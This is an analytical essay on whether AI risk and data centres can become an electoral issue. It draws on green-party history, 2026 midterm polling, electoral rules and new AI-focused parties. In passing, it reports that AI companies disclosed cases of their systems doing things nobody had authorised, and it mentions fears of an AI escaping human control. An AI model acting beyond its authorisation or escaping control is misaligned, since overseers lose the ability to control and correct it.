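Attention to an issue helps a party only if voters connect the two. Political scientists call this link issue ownership. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections*, Petrocik (1996) argued that voters think each party handles certain problems better, and that candidates try to make the election about the problems their own party owns. If voters think one party is better at handling health care, that party benefits when people are worried about hospitals, even if neither party has changed its policy.

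In *Issue salience, issue ownership, and issue-based vote choice*, Bélanger and Meguid (2008) used Canadian election surveys and found that a party's reputation on an issue affected people's votes only if they thought the issue was important. This helps explain why green parties can gain and lose support so fast. Voters associate them with the environment more strongly than they associate most parties with any issue, but when voters become more concerned about inflation or war, green parties usually have a much weaker reputation on those issues.

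More Americans side with the Democrats than with the Republicans on the environment, but neither party has a clear lead on AI. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveyed 3,554 adults for Pew in July and asked which party they agreed with on twelve kinds of policy. On the environment and climate, 44 per cent agreed with the Democrats and 30 per cent with the Republicans. On AI the parties were practically tied, at 22 and 23 per cent, and 51 per cent agreed with neither. The next highest share agreeing with neither party was 33 per cent, on the budget deficit.

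In the summer of 2026, voters did not clearly associate AI policy with any one party. This left room for a new campaign, or for whichever party took up the issue first. It also left people who worried about AI with no obvious way to vote on it, because they could not tell which party would do more.

Data centres may be a different matter. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll in which voters in battleground areas gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue. The figure comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group with reasons to want Democrats to campaign on data centres. Democrats also did well nearly everywhere in that election. Still, even half that lead would be large.

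### Nuclear accidents, heat and the green vote

Green parties have several times gained votes soon after a disaster. The official results below are from the last election before a nuclear accident and the first two after it.

| Election after the accident | Time since the accident | Green vote before (%) | Green vote after (%) | Next election (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, federal, 1987 | 9 months (Chernobyl) | 5.6 | 8.3 | 4.8 (western states) |
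| France, presidential, 1988 | 2 years (Chernobyl) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Baden-Württemberg, state, 2011 | 16 days (Fukushima) | 11.7 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate, state, 2011 | 16 days (Fukushima) | 4.6 | 15.4 | 5.3 |
| Germany, federal, 2013 | 2½ years (Fukushima) | 10.7 | 8.4 | 8.9 |

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. Seven weeks later, the Greens' share of the vote in the West German state of Lower Saxony rose only from 6.5 to 7.1 per cent. The Greens gained more in the federal election of January 1987, but they had lost that gain by 1990. In France, which relied far more on nuclear power, the green candidate for president in 1988 did no better than the one in 1981. People in both countries followed the disaster on the news, but it evidently did not affect their votes in the same way.

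The most dramatic case is the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which voted on 27 March 2011, 16 days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The Greens doubled their share of the vote, and together with the Social Democrats they won 71 seats, against 67 for the governing Christian Democrats and their liberal allies. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green politician to lead a German state. His opponent, Stefan Mappus, had pushed to keep reactors running longer, and the state had two nuclear power stations, so voters frightened by the news from Japan had a local reason to worry and a local politician to vote against.

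But Fukushima cannot explain the whole result. The Greens had opposed a plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main railway station, against which thousands of people had been protesting, and some polls had already put the party near 30 per cent in the autumn of 2010. The accident may have brought back voters the party had lost over the winter.

Rhineland-Palatinate voted on the same day, and the Greens' share there more than tripled. Five years later they lost nearly all of that gain, while in Baden-Württemberg they came first. Both states had voted in the same month as the accident and were equally far from it. The gain seems to have lasted in Baden-Württemberg because the Greens had used it to win the leadership of the government, with a popular figure in charge, whereas in Rhineland-Palatinate they had been the junior partner.

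The national effect was brief. The polling firm Forsa put the Greens at 28 per cent in April 2011, but they won less than a third of that share at the next federal election.

Election results can't separate the effect of an accident from the effects of everything else that happened between two votes. *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015) used a better design, based on large surveys in Germany, Switzerland and Britain in which the same people are interviewed every year. The Fukushima accident happened during fieldwork, so the study could compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Concern about the environment rose significantly among Germans, and so did support for the Greens. In Switzerland and Britain, support for green parties rose only among people who lived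 near a reactor.

The study also gives a reason the effect faded. The German government shut its oldest reactors within days and decided that summer to close the rest. Concern then fell, particularly among women, Green supporters and people living near the oldest plants. The closures were a success for campaigners, but they also removed a reason to vote Green.

The German Greens have done better near nuclear plants, which suggests that a facility can keep an issue important to nearby voters even in years without an accident. Schumacher (2014) examined this pattern in *An Empirical Study of the Determinants of Green Party Voting* by comparing results across the country. A comparison of places can't show what individual voters were thinking, and the people living nearby include the plants' workers, who have the most to lose from closure.

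In *Climate change experiences raise environmental concerns and promote Green voting* (2022), Hoffmann, Muttarak and colleagues matched detailed weather records to regional survey results from 34 European countries and European Parliament election results from 28. Unusual warmth, heat episodes and dry spells raised both environmental concern and the Green vote. The effect was stronger in cooler regions than around the Mediterranean, where people are more used to heat. It also depended on regional income and appeared only where economic conditions were favourable, which fits the view that environmental policy is a luxury good.

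A disaster can raise the green vote by several percentage points or more, but the gain often disappears by the next election. The gain tends to be larger where people think a similar disaster could happen to them.

### How AI ranked in the 2026 midterms

After a year of vocal opposition to AI, the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of how much the issue mattered to voters. Surveys taken around the vote seem to contradict each other. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but in Cygnal's survey AI ranked last, at 1 per cent.

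*Data Center Doldrums*, a pollster's review of the results, contains most of the relevant figures (Lundry, 2026). The 56 per cent of voters in NBC's poll who called AI data centres a crucial or major factor consisted of 23 per cent who said "crucial" and 33 per cent who said "major". The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, found a similar share, about one in four, who called them crucial (PBS News, 2026). Other issues ranked higher in both polls. In NBC's, 90 per cent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 per cent the cost of living, 74 per cent the war in Iran and 73 per cent immigration enforcement.

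Rankings from before the election look much the same. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as the top issues in October. Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84 per cent of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote.

AI came up even less often when pollsters let people name an issue in their own words. In July, Daniller and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, and 29 per cent named an economic subject. AI was not on the published list, which included answers given by as few as 4 per cent of people, such as foreign policy.

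Senior congressional staff had a similar impression. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. Only 6 per cent included AI or data centres, compared with 93 per cent for the cost of living. Politicians will fear punishment over AI only if their advisers believe that voters care about it, and very few advisers did in April.

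### Rating issues and choosing one

Most of the difference between 56 per cent and 1 per cent comes from the kind of question asked. NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately, so they could call any number of issues important. The five NBC figures above add up to 382 per cent, so the average voter called nearly four of those five issues crucial or major. Buchanan's figure comes from a question that measured each issue's share of what drove the vote, and those shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

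If every voter cared most about prices and second most about AI, 100 per cent could rate AI a major factor in a poll, but 0 per cent would name it when asked for their single most important issue. Both results would be correct, but neither would show how many people had changed their vote because of AI.

The table lists the main results by question type. The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters on 29 October, with funding from OpenAI.

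| Survey | What voters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rated AI and data centres as a factor | 56% crucial or major, 23% crucial |
| AP Voter Poll | Rated AI data centres as a factor | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Said how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced them | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Said first whether those positions influenced them at all | 33% yes |
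| TrueDot, most important issue | Chose one issue from 15 | 3% data centres |
| NBC poll, October | Named the most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | Said what drove their vote | 1% AI |

TrueDot divided its sample at random. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and followed up only with people who said yes. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap between the halves must come almost entirely from the wording. Asking "how much" implies that there was some influence, and many people go along with that.

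OpenAI's funding is a reason for caution about the 3 per cent, since the company would presumably prefer to hear that data centres do not decide elections. But NBC's October poll found the same figure without OpenAI's money. It would also be hard to produce the gap between the two halves by choosing friendly respondents, since both halves came from the same pool.

Asking people to choose a single issue also introduces bias, because issues overlap. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills. Someone who blames a data centre for a high bill may well pick "cost of living" as the most important issue, and would then count as not caring about data centres. Christian Britschgi, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason and supports data centres, made this argument the day after the election. He added that even 3 per cent was a large rise from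 2024, when hardly anyone would have named data centres.

Three per cent of voters could decide a close race. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if half of that 3 per cent switched in the same direction, the margin would move by 3 points. But most of them probably did not switch, because the people angriest about an issue often already support the party that agrees with them.

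The exit polls are one way to check whether opinion on data centres overcame party loyalty. In the CBS News poll, 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents voted for Democratic candidates. This does not show that the issue won those candidates any votes, since Democrats were more likely to be opponents in the first place. It also reports that Republicans who opposed data centres still predominantly voted Republican, which suggests that the issue mattered less to most of them than their party did.

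Advertising provides some weaker evidence. Britschgi notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. He suspects that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, leaving voters no choice on the issue. The advertisements may not have caused the poor results, since Democrats in difficult districts may have been more likely to try a new subject.

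Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, concluded that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results, although their organisation would have gained from a bolder claim. The best estimate from this evidence is that AI and data centres were one consideration for between a third and a half of voters and the main one for a few percent. Almost all of these questions mentioned data centres, so the share who voted mainly on AI risk must be even smaller.

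### Data centres and nuclear plants

Nuclear plants gave the German Greens a visible target for protest in what was otherwise a technical argument about energy. In 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in Baden-Württemberg, and the plant never opened. Data centres now play a somewhat similar part, since they are large, visible and owned by distant companies. On the day of the US midterms, voters backed restrictions on data centres in almost every local ballot on the issue.

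Opposition to data centres grew fast. After the state elections of 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a September poll in which 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. By the following May, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed having an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). NBC and CBS both put opposition at 76 per cent in November. The questions were worded differently, so the size of the change is uncertain, but such a rise in about a year is unusual.

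Opposition to data centres is also very local. Lundry cites a Stockton University survey in which New Jersey residents split 40 to 40 on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 per cent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 per cent opposed one in their own town. Nuclear power has local opponents too, as Schumacher's findings show, but a reactor accident can harm people hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a resident who keeps a data centre out of town has solved most of the problem that bothered them.

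Their reasons also differ from the campaigners'. In TrueDot's survey, 23 per cent named electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, 15 per cent named harms from AI, 15 per cent named strain on the grid and 13 per cent named water use. When TrueDot asked what had affected people's votes, 28 per cent chose "politicians aren't listening" and 23 per cent chose the data centres themselves.

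These figures may understate how much AI has to do with it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. In the focus groups Mills describes, people told Buchanan that the buildings were "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about specific things AI had done than about a world changing too fast for them to control. Voters who feel this way might find it easier to talk about their power bills.

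Blocking a data centre does less to remove the danger campaigners fear than blocking a nuclear reactor did. People at Wyhl feared the planned reactor itself, so stopping it removed the danger. An AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous if it had been trained in another county. Blocking enough data centres would slow AI development, which some campaigners want, but blocking one mostly moves the project elsewhere. The people who fight data centres may or may not go on to support limits on AI itself.

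Nuclear plants also helped the Greens for decades, as German reactors kept running and trains carrying radioactive waste to the storage site at Gorleben drew protesters year after year. Data centres and electricity bills will presumably be around for decades too. But if utilities made the companies pay for their own power, much of the grievance could disappear while the buildings stayed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found lower opposition on 23 November than the exit polls had three weeks before. The gap more likely reflects a different question and sample than a sudden change of mind, though later polls should make this clearer.

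### Did the AI incidents of 2026 change opinion?

If disasters can move green votes, AI accidents might move votes on AI risk. The autumn of 2026 was a reasonable test, because in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, AI companies disclosed cases in which their systems had done things nobody had authorised. The rush to join Pause AI UK shows that his warning affected some people who were ready to act.

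An effect on the wider public is much harder to find, mainly because few survey questions were asked both before and after the incidents. Pew's latest measure of general concern dates from June. The AP-NORC question about the speed of AI, the Bryson Gillette survey on superintelligence and Quinnipiac's question about human survival each provide a single measurement from September or October. High figures in October could mean that the incidents frightened people, or that people already felt that way in the spring.

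PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that when pollsters repeated a question about AI's effect on the environment, Americans had become more concerned over the preceding year. That poll came out in mid-September, too early to reflect most of the autumn's news, and the sharp turn against data centres had largely happened by May. The changes in opinion that surveys found in 2026 were therefore probably caused more by electricity, water and construction than by misbehaving AI.

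There are reasons to expect a small effect. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, and Germans could see their own country's reactors from the road. The AI incidents of 2026 did little direct damage by comparison, and most people learned about them from a company's report. In Britain and Switzerland, the Fukushima accident changed support for green parties only among people living near a reactor. It is unclear who, if anyone, would feel similarly close to an AI system, though it could be everyone who uses one.

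A better test would follow Goebel and colleagues in using a survey that happened to be under way when an incident became public. Interviewers would ask about loss of control separately from jobs and data centres, and interview the same people again six months later to see whether the fear had lasted. Failing that, Quinnipiac could repeat its September question in the same words, which would at least show whether the share of people very concerned about human survival had risen or fallen from 38 per cent.

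## How electoral rules and institutions help or block a new movement

Perhaps 3 per cent of American voters cared most about data centres in 2026, and fewer voted mainly on AI risk. How much such a small group can achieve by voting depends on its country's electoral rules. In the Netherlands, a party with 1 per cent of the national vote gets a seat in parliament. In Britain or the United States, 1 per cent spread evenly over the country elects nobody. People there who care most about a minority issue need other ways to gain influence, such as party primaries, state laws or local ballot measures.

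### Duverger's two effects

In his classic account, *Les partis politiques* (1951), the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality voting favours two large parties, partly because of how votes are counted and partly because of how people behave when they know the rules.

The mechanical effect comes from how votes are converted into seats. In a district with one seat, votes for losing candidates elect nobody, so a party that comes third everywhere can collect millions of votes and win no seats, but a party of the same size whose voters all live in one region can win dozens.

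The psychological effect is that people who expect their favourite candidate to lose may vote for the better of the two front-runners instead. Politicians and donors often make the same calculation months before the election, which leaves a small party short of good candidates and money.

A vote for a party that wins no seats looks wasted again at the next election, so the two effects reinforce each other. But tactical voting can start to help a small party in a district once voters think it can win there. In 2024 the Greens got 13 per cent in Gorton and Denton, a Manchester constituency where Labour took half the vote. At a by-election there in February 2026, they presented themselves as the party best placed to beat the right-wing Reform UK, and won with about 41 per cent.

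### The share of the vote a party needs

The main difference between voting systems is district magnitude. Tilles (2021), in *Where the Grass is Greener*, estimates the share of a district's vote that a party needs for its first seat with a formula from the political scientist Arend Lijphart:

T = 75% / (M + 1)

The percentage of the vote a party needs, T, is 75/(M + 1), where M is the district magnitude, or number of seats in the district. T is 37.5 per cent in a district with one seat and 6.8 per cent in a district with ten. The Dutch parliament's 150 seats are in effect filled from a single national district, so T is only about 0.5 per cent.

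The formula gives the midpoint between the share of the vote that guarantees a party a seat and the lower share that can win one in favourable conditions. Under the most common proportional counting method, a party is certain of a seat if it wins more than 100/(M + 1) per cent of the vote, where M is the number of seats in the district. That is more than half the vote when there is one seat and just over 9 per cent when there are ten. If many parties split the rest of the vote, about half that share can be enough. Caroline Lucas became Britain's first Green MP in 2010 with 31 per cent of the vote in Brighton Pavilion, because three other parties divided most of the remainder.

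If a country also sets a legal threshold, a party must clear the higher of the two barriers. Germany distributes hundreds of seats in proportion to national votes, so without its 5 per cent threshold a party could enter parliament with a fraction of 1 per cent of the vote.

The formula applies to one district at a time. It can't convert a party's national vote share into seats under plurality voting, because the number of seats it wins depends on where its voters live.

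### Green votes and the seats they produced

| Election | System | Green vote (%) | Green seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1980 | Proportional, 5% threshold | 1.5 | 0 of 497 |
| West Germany, 1983 | Proportional, 5% threshold | 5.6 | 27 of 498 |
| France, European election, 1989 | Proportional, 5% threshold | 10.6 | 9 of 81 |
| UK, European election, 1989 | Plurality | 14.5 | 0 of 81 |
| UK, European election, 1999 | Proportional | 6.3 | 2 of 87 |
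| UK, general election, 2024 | Plurality | 6.7 | 4 of 650 |
| New Zealand, 1990 | Plurality | 6.8 | 0 of 97 |
| New Zealand, 1999 | Proportional, 5% threshold | 5.2 | 7 of 120 |
| United States, president, 2000 | Plurality in nearly every state | 2.7 | 0 of 538 electors |

The British Greens won no seats in the 1989 European Parliament election. In 1999, after the government switched European elections to proportional representation, they won their first two seats with less than half their 1989 vote share. British general elections still use plurality voting, so the Greens have learned to concentrate their effort in particular constituencies. In 2024 they won four seats, all in places they had targeted for years and each with over 40 per cent of the vote. Under full proportionality, their national share would have given them about 43 seats.

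The results of the Alliance, a group of small left-wing parties that included the Greens, show the effect of New Zealand's electoral reform even more clearly than the country's two green results. In 1993, at the last election under plurality voting, the Alliance won 18 per cent of the vote and two seats. In 1996, at the first proportional election, its share fell to 10 per cent but it won 13 seats, three of which went to Greens.

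Proportional systems can be harsh too, because a threshold turns a small difference in votes into a large one in seats. In 1990 the western German Greens got 4.8 per cent of the vote in the western states and lost all their seats. That year a party needed 5 per cent in either the east or the west to get its share of seats in both. A separate alliance of eastern Greens and civil rights activists won eight seats, and if the two groups had run as one party, the eastern result would have saved the western seats. In New Zealand in 1999, the Greens seemed on election night to have missed the threshold, and got in only after officials counted the late votes.

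The American Green Party has never won a seat in Congress, and only a handful of its members have sat in state legislatures, including one each in California, Maine and Arkansas. In the 2000 presidential election, Green candidate Ralph Nader got about 97,000 votes in Florida. George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes, and with it the presidency, and many Democrats blamed Nader. The party's 2004 candidate received 0.1 per cent of the national vote.

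### Why the rules change seats more than votes

Grant and Tilley found no significant relationship between district magnitude and the green vote, although the psychological effect should make green parties less popular in countries whose districts elect few members. Their finding is consistent with the table, because they studied votes and the differences in the table are mostly in seats.

Fear of wasting a vote still has surprisingly little effect, perhaps because it exists under both kinds of system. A German who supports a party with 3 per cent faces much the same problem as a British voter whose party is running third. Some people also vote to express a view and don't mind losing. The British figures suggest that the importance of an election matters as much as its rules. The Greens won 14.5 per cent in the 1989 European election and 0.5 per cent at the general election three years later,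 both under plurality voting. Presumably many people were willing to risk wasting a vote for the European Parliament, but not when choosing a prime minister.

Seats do a lot to help a movement last, even if they don't reflect how popular a party is. Elected members have salaries, staff and attention from journalists, and they can bargain with other parties. After Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, the left-wing opposition had 176 seats and the right-wing parties 173, and forming a government took until the end of November. A new party that had just cleared the 4 per cent threshold would have had about 14 seats, probably enough to deny either side a majority. In Britain, 4 per cent of the vote spread evenly across the country would have won the same party no seats.

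### European and regional elections as a first foothold

Rüdig's *Green parties and elections to the European Parliament, 1979–2019* traces how much green parties owed to the first direct European elections, which took place just as the environmental and anti-nuclear movements were looking for ways to influence governments.

West Germany's rules for the 1979 European election let organisations that weren't parties put up national lists, which suited activists who distrusted parties. Their list won 3.2 per cent of the vote and no seats, but it received 4.8 million Deutschmarks because the German state funds political groups according to their votes. When the Greens became a party in January 1980, they used part of the money to set up a national office with permanent staff and passed two-thirds to their regional branches. That March they entered the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg with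 5.3 per cent of the vote. Their national breakthrough came in 1983.

The rules were harder on British greens. Each candidate had to pay a deposit, parties got no public funding and the European election used single-seat districts, so in 1979 the Ecology Party, as the Green Party was then called, contested only three of them. Broadcasting rules helped it more. The party put up more than 50 candidates at the general election that May, which qualified it for a national party broadcast, and its membership rose from under 1,000 in 1978 to more than 5,000 in 1980.

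European elections also pushed quarrelling groups to work together. Belgium's French-speaking ecologists united under one name for the 1979 contest and entered the national parliament two years later. In France, two rival green lists won 6.7 per cent between them in 1984, but each missed the 5 per cent threshold. In the Netherlands, a European seat was much harder to win than a national one because the country had only 25 seats in the European Parliament. The Dutch Radicals, a small left-wing party, won just 1.7 per cent in 1979. They then joined two other parties in an alliance that won two seats in 1984 and later became GreenLeft. The high barrier helped by pushing these parties to unite, though all three already had national seats to fall back on.

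Voters tend to treat European Parliament elections as less important than national ones. In 1980 the political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called them "second-order elections", in which voters feel freer to support a small party or punish the government. But this does not fully explain the greens' success. Tilles compared the 2019 European results in Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland and Sweden with the previous national ones, and found that the greens gained consistently while small parties in general did not. She attributes this partly to voters caring about different issues in European elections, and partly to how green parties campaigned. Her sample is small, and support for the greens was rising across much of Europe at the time, so some might also have done better in a national vote held that spring.

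If voters think of the climate as a European matter, they might come to think of AI that way too, since the EU has the power to regulate it. The next European election is in 2029. Germany elects 96 members of the European Parliament and had no legal threshold in 2024, when an animal protection party won a seat with 1.4 per cent of the vote. A single-issue party on AI would need about the same share to win a seat there under the same rules.

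### How governments received the anti-nuclear movements

Elections are only one way into a political system. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Herbert Kitschelt, 1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. In the 1970s, these movements had similar aims but used different tactics and got different results.

Kitschelt sorted the countries by two features. The first was whether the political system was open, meaning that newcomers could easily get a hearing, or closed. A system may be open because, for instance, several parties compete for newcomers' support, the legislature is independent of the government or interest groups are regularly consulted. The second was how well a government could carry out a policy it had chosen, which depends on how centralised the state is, how much control it has over industry and whether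 courts can obstruct it.

| Country | Access for newcomers | Government's ability to carry out policy | Main tactics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Lobbying, elections, a referendum | Parliament capped the programme at 12 reactors and promised to close them by 2010 |
| United States | Open | Weak | Licensing hearings, lawsuits, state ballot measures | Delays, higher costs and many cancelled plants |
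| France | Closed | Strong | Demonstrations and site occupations | The programme went ahead almost unchanged |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Occupations and mass protest, alongside lawsuits | Long delays, and a new party |

In the open systems, anti-nuclear activists mostly worked through existing channels. Sweden's Centre Party took up their cause and won the prime minister's office in 1976. American activists challenged reactors at licensing hearings and in court. In the closed systems, activists turned to confrontation. French police killed a protester in 1977 at Creys-Malville, the site of an experimental reactor, and the government still finished it. West Germany's government was almost as unwilling to listen, but the country's states and courts could delay a project for years.

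Kitschelt's comparison helps explain where green parties came from. French and German activists had reason to want a new party because they were shut out of policymaking. Germany's voting system gave such a party a realistic chance of success, but France's national voting system favoured large parties, and French activists did not form a lasting party until 1984. American activists achieved enough through agencies and courts that few of them needed a new party.

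But with only one country for each of the four combinations of the two features, anything else peculiar to a country could explain its result. American utilities, for example, were cancelling reactors partly because interest rates had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Openness also changes with governments. François Mitterrand cancelled a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff in Brittany soon after he became president in 1981, although many French activists later accused him of betraying them. Sweden also did not keep its promise, and six of the twelve reactors are still running.

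### Parties founded on AI

At least one party founded on AI risk has tried to win seats in a national election. RegleraAI.nu, a self-described single-issue party, campaigned for the Swedish election of 13 September 2026, calling for an AI pause and a national AI safety institute. Its founder, Axel Wennström, works as an AI safety engineer in San Francisco. Its other leaders are Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in Gothenburg, and Hugo Eberhard, a software developer.

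Taking part in a Swedish election is much easier than winning seats. 165 parties registered for the parliamentary vote, according to *Fler anmälda partier än någonsin deltar i årets val* (2026), a notice from Valmyndigheten, the national election authority. A party generally needs 4 per cent of the vote to enter parliament, which in 2026 meant about 271,000 votes, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Den nya riksdagen efter valet* (2026). Each party also has its own ballot paper, and polling officials supply papers only for parties that have won more than 1 per cent in a recent parliamentary election. Other parties have to get their papers to the polling stations themselves, and RegleraAI.nu was asking for volunteers to distribute its papers.

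The parties that won no seats took 1.58 per cent of the vote between them, according to Valmyndigheten's *Results of the 2026 elections to the Riksdag* (2026). RegleraAI.nu got fewer than 1,000 votes, or less than 0.015 per cent. Even under Dutch rules, it would have needed at least 45 times that share to win a seat.

This was a very poor result, but it is little evidence of how many Swedes worry about AI. A new party with almost no ballot papers, facing a 4 per cent threshold, would do badly whatever issue it campaigned on. Larger parties have also missed the threshold. Feminist Initiative won 3.1 per cent in 2014 and no seats. The far-right Sweden Democrats won 2.9 per cent in 2006, which was enough for state funding, and entered parliament four years later. An AI party could follow that route, but it would first need about 170,000 votes to qualify for the funding.

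The campaign got more attention than votes. Swedish public radio gave three Saturday debates to AI, and *Då är loppet redan kört* (Heath, 2026) recounts that Häggström raised the question of a pause in one of them. In the last debate, which included all eight parliamentary parties, the minister responsible for digital policy was asked about researchers' warnings of a threat to humanity's existence. He did not share their view, and added that if they were right, the race was already over, since a single Swedish minister could hardly influence the Chinese government. Heath noticed that the politicians went quieter whenever the discussion turned to questions specific to AI. *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar* (Arpi, 2026) similarly complained that the election debate kept turning into an argument about conditions for business.

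By December the most visible Swedish campaigners were acting as a pressure group again. In *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten*, written for Pause AI Sweden, Hådén (2026) called for the left and right blocs to cooperate and announced demonstrations for the following day.

A party can also focus on AI without being worried about its risks. Flamman's *AI-parti ställer upp i valet* describes another Swedish "AI party" of 2026, which artists created with a chatbot version of the murdered prime minister Olof Palme as its leader. The most successful technology party is probably Japan's Team Mirai, which wants the country to adopt AI faster and use it to modernise government. Its founder, the engineer and science fiction writer Takahiro Anno, had come fifth in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo with about 155,000 votes. Because only one candidate could win, he gained publicity but no office.

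Anno founded Team Mirai in May 2025. Two months later it won 2.6 per cent of the list vote in the election for Japan's upper house, which fills 50 seats through a single nationwide list vote. Under the seat formula, a party needs about 1.5 per cent of that vote to win a seat, so Anno was elected. Because it passed 2 per cent, Team Mirai also gained legal recognition as a party and a right to public money. In the lower house election of February 2026 it won 11 seats with nearly 7 per cent of the list vote. It won all 11 in the proportional tier, where regional blocks have between 6 and 28 seats, and none in the 289 single-seat districts.

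Team Mirai shows that a proportional tier can let a technology party form a parliamentary group within nine months of its founding. It is much weaker evidence of what an AI risk party could do, because it offers voters benefits they can enjoy soon, such as simpler public services, while a party seeking a pause in AI development would ask them to give something up to avoid a danger they have not seen. Team Mirai also stood out in 2026 by refusing to promise a cut in the consumption tax, so some of its voters may not have been thinking about AI at all.

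### Primaries and state legislatures in the United States

American electoral rules make it nearly hopeless to found a party on AI risk. Unlike most parliamentary systems, however, they let a movement compete for a major party's nomination without the party leaders' permission, because voters choose each party's candidates in primary elections.

Few people vote in primaries, so a committed minority counts for more. Suppose, for illustration, that 300,000 people vote in a congressional district in November and that 3 per cent of them, or 9,000, vote mainly on AI risk. If half of these are Democrats and all of them vote in a Democratic primary with 50,000 voters, they cast 9 per cent of the votes, which could easily decide a race between several candidates. The green movement offers a real example. In 2018 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez won a New York primary with about 17,000 votes, defeating one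 of the most senior Democrats in Congress. Eight months later she introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution for a vast programme of climate spending, and most of the leading Democratic candidates for president soon endorsed it.

Money also has more effect in a small contest, and the AI industry has more of it than the campaigners. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million when it launched in August 2025, and supported candidates in both parties. A movement that wins mainly in one party's primaries also risks having its issue identified with that party.

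State legislatures are a second route, which environmentalists used early. California limited pollution from cars before the federal government did, and Congress let it keep stricter standards, which other states could later copy. Similarly, in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with its own version. Supporters did not need an AI party to pass either law. Because most of the big American AI companies are based in California, a law there applies to them wherever their customers live.

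But Congress can override the states. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions, passed by Congress, cancelling California's permission to set some of its car standards, which the state had first received more than half a century earlier. The next month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules, but the industry has kept asking for one.

By Kitschelt's measures, the United States is still open to newcomers and still bad at carrying out national policy. This combination helped opponents of nuclear power because a utility needed a licence before it could build a reactor. Each hearing or lawsuit was a chance to stop the project, and delay alone could ruin it. An American company needs no comparable licence to train an AI system. In the Newsweek discussion that Mills covers, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said a federal agency should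 evaluate systems before their release. To make that a requirement, campaigners would have to push a law through Congress, where the industry would have many opportunities to block it.

### The 41 local votes on data centres

Data centres are the part of the AI industry that does need local permission, and their opponents won 40 of the 41 local votes held on 3 November 2026. In the spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed at least five votes planned for the whole year, in California, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. That proposal also covered other kinds of development, so the result may not have been a vote in favour of data centres.

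Ballot measures can produce these results even though only 1 per cent of voters told Cygnal that AI drove their vote. When people choose between candidates, they weigh data centres against prices, health care and party loyalty. In a ballot measure they vote on data centres alone, so a majority can win even if it hardly cares about the issue. Party loyalty also matters less. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the same discussion, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that had restricted data centres.

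The 41 contests were not a random sample of the country, since most presumably took place where a project was planned and residents had already organised against it. That bias is less likely to explain the 13 defeats for the developers' side, because whoever put those proposals forward hoped to win. Together with polls in which three-quarters of voters opposed a local data centre, those defeats suggest that the industry would lose such a vote almost anywhere.

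A statewide measure would help AI risk campaigners more than a local one, because a project blocked in one town can move to another. About half of US states let citizens propose laws or constitutional amendments by petition. Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* describes a proposal in Ohio to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites use many times that, so such a ban would keep them out of the state. In principle, campaigners could also use petitions to propose mandatory safety tests or licences for the most powerful models.

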